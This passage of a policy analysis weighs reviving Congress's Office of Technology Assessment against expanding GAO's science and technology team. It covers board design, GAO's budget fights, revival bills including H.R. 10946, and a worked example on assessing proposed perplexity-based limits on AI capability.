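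The board did not save OTA, and Graves and Schuman also see dangers in reviving one while the parties are so polarised. Board members could hold up reports by failing to meet, or use their position to suppress work on controversial subjects. The 1972 Act lets the Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint all the members, so a majority party could fill the other party's seats with that party's moderates or mavericks. The Comptroller General, by contrast, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed by Congress only for limited reasons.

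A 2005 draft of the bill to create an assessment centre in GAO offered a compromise. It included a board of members, but in a more advisory role, and the Comptroller General would make most final decisions.

GAO can write assessments without a board. OTA's board usually approved proposals by acclamation, so it probably did more for the office's political support than for the quality of its reports. STAA has no comparable group of members of Congress from both parties to defend it when money is short.

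### Money

The National Academy of Public Administration panel thought technology assessment would be safer inside GAO, which had broad support, than in a new agency. That argument was reasonable in 2019 but looks less convincing now.

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut GAO's budget for fiscal 2026 by $396.5 million, or 49 per cent. About 2,200 employees could lose their jobs, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of* (Duffany, 2025), an article for an advocacy group that favours reviving OTA. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, said GAO would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress, and GAO officials feared that technology assessment might end.

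GAO had been investigating whether the White House budget office was illegally withholding money that Congress had provided. The committee's chair, Tom Cole, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". The quarrel had little to do with technology, but the same complaint could be made about STAA, because GAO often starts technology assessments on its own authority.

The House committee's cut does not appear to have survived. In November 2026, Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* described a proposed $860 million for GAO as an increase of nearly 6 per cent over fiscal 2026. That puts the fiscal 2026 budget at about $812 million, roughly the amount the House committee had wanted to halve.

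Senate Republican appropriators proposed the $860 million for fiscal 2027 in a draft bill released on 12 November. Their committee had not debated or voted on any of that year's spending bills. In May, the House Appropriations Committee had advanced a version that would cut GAO's funding by 25 per cent. Congress has to settle the difference or pass another stopgap before current funding runs out on 11 December.

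Neither figure shows how much STAA would get. Graves pointed out in 2021 that the team had no budget line of its own, which lets GAO's leaders shrink it to protect audits. GAO has also lacked a permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025.

A revived OTA would not necessarily be safer than GAO's STAA team. Congress closed the original OTA, whereas GAO seems to have survived a proposal to halve its budget. STAA is probably less likely to be abolished than a small independent office would be, but it can be harmed by disputes it has no part in.

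### GAO's claim to have closed the gaps

In March 2025 GAO told Congress that it had "substantially closed the gaps" identified in the 2019 review. GAO was judging its own work, because House appropriators had asked it to report on its efforts. The panel had recommended an independent review two years after Congress carried out its proposals.

GAO's claim is strongest for consultation. Committees and members' offices use its technical consultations, which is at least some evidence of demand. The claim is weaker for medium-length reports. GAO cites its two-page Spotlights, but the National Academy of Public Administration had in mind longer reports with policy options and original information from the people affected. The Academy's panel had discussed the first Spotlights as quick-turnaround support, an area where it found no gap. GAO's newer, shorter technology assessments are a better match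 for what the Academy described.

On networking, GAO wrote in 2025 that it was still "enhancing" its process for connecting Congress with outside experts. Its horizon-scanning series had produced only one report. The panel had warned that occasional scans do not give effective early warning and that scanning has to become "a way of doing business". GAO had narrowed all four gaps, but "substantially closed" overstates its progress on at least networking and horizon scanning.

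A more basic limitation of GAO's figures is that they mostly measure what GAO produced and whom it contacted. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, STAA's leaders and the chief scientist met with 15 committees, six members and the staff of 39 members. A series of expert talks drew staff from 14 committees and 50 members' offices. GAO also reported responding to every congressional request on science and technology.

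None of this shows whether GAO's assessments changed any decisions in Congress. GAO's total includes every assessment equally, whether it changed a bill or nobody read it. Better evidence would have to come from Congress, for example from interviews with committee staff or records of how they drafted a bill.

The same caution applies to OTA's output. Some of the panel's interviewees said that OTA's reports had not been critical to Congress's decisions.

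### Whether Congress can use the advice

Some people think the main problem is a lack of absorptive capacity in Congress, meaning the ability of members and their staff to find, understand and use advice. If that capacity is low, neither GAO nor a revived OTA will be enough.

The staffing figures in Graves and Schuman support this view. House committees had 1,947 staff in 1994 and 1,306 in 1996. The House science committee's staff fell from 92 in 1994 to 51 in 2016. Over the same period, the staff of House leaders grew from 112 to 239, and leaders took over many decisions that committees used to make. These figures are now a decade old, so the situation may have changed. Graves and Schuman concluded that a new OTA would be "not a panacea" and might be less effective than the old one, because there would be fewer specialists to use its reports.

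The National Academy of Public Administration panel recommended that every major committee have at least one science adviser, paid by the proposed new office. It also wanted more fellowships for scientists in Congress and more hearings. Across Congress, it found the highest demand for quick answers, consultation and introductions to experts. Several members and staff wanted experts who would tell them "you need to do this", which neither GAO's assessments nor OTA's were meant to do.

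In an essay for the think tank AEI, M. Anthony Mills argued that Congress lacks expert information and has also given up its role as a place to deliberate about the social and ethical effects of technology. Mills argued that a re-established OTA could help restore that role. Low capacity is therefore not automatically an argument for staying with GAO.

Advisers can add to the capacity of the people they advise, which is a reason not to cut off advice. By late 2022, GAO's training sessions on AI oversight had reached more than 500 congressional staff, according to Persons. OTA's experts worked as a kind of shared staff for committees that could not afford their own.

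Deciding where to spend any additional money is harder. Graves and Schuman also wanted more experts on committees, but thought technology assessment offered the best return when money was short. They gave no estimate to support this, and the panel's emphasis on committee advisers seems more persuasive. GAO's recent cybersecurity assessment, for example, has 16 policy options. Committee staff still have to work out which of them belong in a bill, and a second assessment from a revived OTA would add to their reading.

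## Proposals to rebuild the office and what they would change for AI

Congress could bring OTA back by funding the office that the 1972 Act still authorises, or by amending the Act first and then funding the office. Funding alone would be simpler, but it would restore the office under its old rules. Amending the Act could fix those rules, but supporters would still have to win funding separately.

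### Funding the 1972 law

The Congressional Research Service found no bills introduced from 1997 to 2000 to revive OTA. In June 2001 Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, introduced one with 87 cosponsors that would have authorised $20 million a year for six years. Holt tried again in 2003 with 65 cosponsors, and in 2007 Senator Chuck Hagel, a Republican, included $25 million a year for OTA in an energy bill. All three bills stalled in committee. They would have achieved less than they seemed to, because OTA already had a legal basis and an authorisation permits spending but provides no money.

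Holt and Mark Takano, a California Democrat, then sought funding through amendments to spending bills. Holt offered amendments in 2011 and 2014, and Takano in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Most would have provided $2.5 million, and all failed. In June 2016 the House rejected Takano's amendment by 179 to 223, so a switch of 23 votes would have reversed the result. Each amendment took its money from another part of Congress's own budget, such as construction at the Capitol or a fund for historic House buildings. This makes the votes hard to interpret, since a member could support the idea of OTA but oppose taking the money from building repairs.

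Democrats won the House in 2018, and in May 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to reopen OTA "using the agency's existing authorization", according to the committee's *Legislative Branch Fiscal Year 2020 Bill At-a-Glance*. The committee expected the office to complement GAO's work.

The $6 million cleared a committee but apparently never passed the full House. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*, an account of that year's funding for Congress, explains that the Rules Committee planned to fold the bill into a larger package, but the House took up the package without it. *US HB2779* (2019), a page from the legislation tracker LegiScan, shows that the original bill got no further than the House calendar. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history of OTA describes the bill as "House-passed", but this looks like a mistake. The final spending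 law, enacted in December 2019, had no money for OTA.

Supporters have repeatedly asked for $6 million. Takano (2024) requested it in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* and proposed, as a fallback, a follow-up to the National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 review that would also consider whether to put STAA into law. According to Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, 34 House Democrats signed a letter in May 2025 asking for the same amount for fiscal 2026. The next month, the House Appropriations Committee voted instead to halve GAO's budget.

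### Amending the law first

In September 2019 Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced nearly identical bills to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and change how it worked. Tillis (2019) said his bill would make OTA "more accessible and responsive to Members' needs". The bills would have let any member request an assessment, and let the office give briefings and help with draft bills without waiting for its board.

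The House version attracted 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York. Takano's group reintroduced it in the next two Congresses with 31 and then 11 cosponsors, all Democrats, by Duffany's count. Tillis sponsored a Senate version again in 2023–24, but his staff later said he did not intend to do so a third time. None of these bills advanced.

Partisanship is only part of the explanation. Republicans controlled the House when it rejected the amendments of 2011 to 2018, but Democrats held both chambers in 2021 and 2022 and still did not advance the bill. The falling number of cosponsors suggests that few members cared enough to work on it. GAO's growing science team also gave them a reason not to pursue it. A House committee on modernising Congress had recommended an improved OTA, but the House left that recommendation out of the resolution it passed in March 2020.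 By 2025 GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, was saying that GAO could "meet almost any congressional S&T need".

### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, with three other Democrats (Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster) and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Obernolte is the first Republican to back a House version since Stefanik. The bill started with five sponsors, one more than the 2023 bill.

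Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reported that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year, and would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. The bill did not specify funding. Its 2023 predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), describes possible mechanisms for much of this, though the sponsors may have changed details since.

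| Feature | 1972 Act | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for an assessment | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Any member or committee, the board, or the director (2023 bill) |
| Who picks the board | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore | Majority and minority leaders jointly (2023 bill) |
| Publication | Optional | Compulsory for the findings of completed analyses (2023 bill) |
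| Quick answers | No deadline | Within two weeks (H.R. 10946) |
| Outside staff | No specific provision for people on leave | Up to one year on leave from their employers (H.R. 10946) |
| Money | Depends on appropriations | None stated (H.R. 10946) |

Under the 2023 text, any member could send a request to the board for review, and the office would decide whether to accept it. The office could give priority to the most important subjects and would have to explain its decisions as far as practicable. Letting any member make requests answers the complaint that OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, but over 500 members could easily ask for more than a small office can deliver.

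The 2023 bill would also have required the office, as far as practicable, to do equal numbers of assessments for each party. This rule would protect a minority party from neglect, but if one party sent few requests, the office might have to turn down good ones from the other. Joint appointment of the board seems a better safeguard, because it would stop a Speaker from filling the minority's seats with members who often break with their own party.

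The two-week deadline is the newest idea and probably the least needed. It can't sensibly apply to full assessments, so it must be meant for short answers, which CRS and GAO already give members, some within a day. A legal deadline could also push a small staff to put quick questions ahead of long studies, which are harder to get elsewhere.

Staff on leave would bring current knowledge, which matters for AI because much of the expertise is inside companies. But a full OTA assessment took 24 months on average, so someone on a one-year leave would often depart before the report came out. An engineer who plans to return to an AI company also has a stake in the findings. The 2023 bill left the policies for these appointments to the board, and they would have to include strict rules on conflicts of interest.

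Unless both chambers pass H.R. 10946 before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Two months is little time to pass the bill, and its predecessors failed in three Congresses.

### The case from AI and the objections

Supporters argue that Congress, with its present resources, cannot keep up with AI. Daniel Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, said in its *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that AI was changing the assumptions behind policy "faster than policymakers can build their own expertise". In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Rep. Casten said he could evaluate energy technologies but lacked the same expertise in cybersecurity. Rep. Obernolte argued that better advice would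 help Congress legislate "without unnecessarily hindering innovation", which gives a Republican wary of regulation a reason to support the office.

The speed of AI is a good argument for more expertise but a weaker one for a new agency. In an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, Erica Goldman, who supports reviving OTA, describes how long the office took to earn trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, appropriators had cut its budget, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board later stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels, and by 1988 the Associated Press was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. A new office might learn from this and move faster, but it would still have to hire people and build a reputation while AI kept changing, whereas GAO already has a team at work.

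The argument about reliance on companies is stronger. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reported that six of the largest technology companies employ about 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Some of the industry's lobbyists are also circulating draft AI bills, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To judge that provision, a member needs to learn, from a better source than the company that wrote it, whether any test could show such a risk before a model's release. If no test can, the power would be almost useless.

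GAO could answer that question too. The Federation describes GAO as mainly evaluating existing programmes, which is true of the agency as a whole but leaves out STAA's AI assessments and its advice on AI bills. The better argument for a second source is that GAO's leaders may cut this work when money is short.

The total cost is a weak objection, because six million dollars is less than 1 per cent of GAO's budget. It is also only about a quarter of what OTA received in fiscal 1995, before adjusting for inflation, so it would be enough to start an office but not to restore one of the old size. However, the money would probably have to come from the same small budget that funds GAO and CRS, and a new office would not be worth weakening them. A duty to coordinate would reduce duplication with GAO, but some overlap would remain because both bodies would write technology assessments with policy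 options.

Partisanship is a more serious problem. The proposed rules could make the office fairer, but one Republican sponsor in the House offers little protection against another attempt to close it. Goldman's main worry is still demand, because OTA never became relevant to what members had to decide. Letting every member request studies would help. The 2023 bill would also have required the board to report each year how many requests the office received and what it did with them. Those figures would be better evidence of demand than a list of cosponsors, but they would be available only after Congress had funded the office.

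### Alternatives that build on GAO

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security, published two competing proposals in July 2026. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) describes a draft bill that would put STAA into law for ten years and provide $13.4 million a year. The team would scan for emerging trends, recruit AI experts, and tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyse. The money comes to about $81,000 for each of the 166 people STAA had in 2024, so it would presumably add to the team's existing funding rather than replace it. STAA has neither a statute nor its own budget line, and the bill would address both without a new agency. The commission was still looking for members to introduce it.

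The other draft would create a small office for a science adviser, as the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019. Under the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), congressional leaders would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA. The office would answer members' requests, help committees recruit their own experts and hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. The briefings could be informative, but they would not reduce Congress's reliance on companies unless the office also brought in people who could challenge what the companies said.

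### An illustration: limits based on perplexity

A dispute from the past week shows what Congress might want from any of these bodies. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

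To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had guessed each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity without extra safeguards.

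On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and disputed the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. Kaplan may well be right, but Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, the limits would apply to both, and Congress would have only their evidence to judge by.

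If a committee asked for an assessment, the assessors would first need to find out whether perplexity tracks the abilities that worry people, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. They could score many models on the same unpublished text, including models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and compare the results with tests of those abilities. They would also try to cheat, to find out whether an inspector could detect it. For instance, a developer can make a model less confident in all its predictions, which usually raises its perplexity without changing the word it ranks first.

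The comparison with people is harder because someone would have to measure how well humans predict text, then show that a model's lead at this task is evidence of a lead at others. The assessors would also have to ask what safeguards count as adequate and who would check them. They would compare perplexity with other triggers for regulation, such as test results on dangerous tasks or the computing power used in training, and estimate what each would cost companies of different sizes.

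Within two weeks, an office could send the committee a short memo that explained perplexity, separated what the companies agree on from what they dispute, and listed the data to demand from each. The memo would be enough to prepare for a hearing, but it could not settle the dispute because the office would still be relying mostly on the companies' figures. GAO or CRS could write such a memo today.

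In three months, about as long as GAO spends on a Spotlight, a team with programmers and computing power could run the comparison on models that anyone can download and test whether the cheating works. Congress would then have some evidence from people with no stake in the answer, though the results might not hold for the companies' strongest private models.

If a full assessment began now and took eighteen months, it would be finished in June 2028. It could draw on private data and a panel of experts who disagree, and set out the policy options properly. But the companies might have stopped using perplexity by then. The committee would therefore do better to ask how the law should measure AI capability in general, and to request preliminary findings while the work is under way, as the 2023 bill would have allowed.

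For AI, the main advantage of a revived OTA would be its board's power to issue subpoenas, which the 2023 bill left in place. AI companies hold the most important evidence and may not volunteer results that hurt their case. Because the board would be evenly split between the parties, it could issue a subpoena only with support from both.
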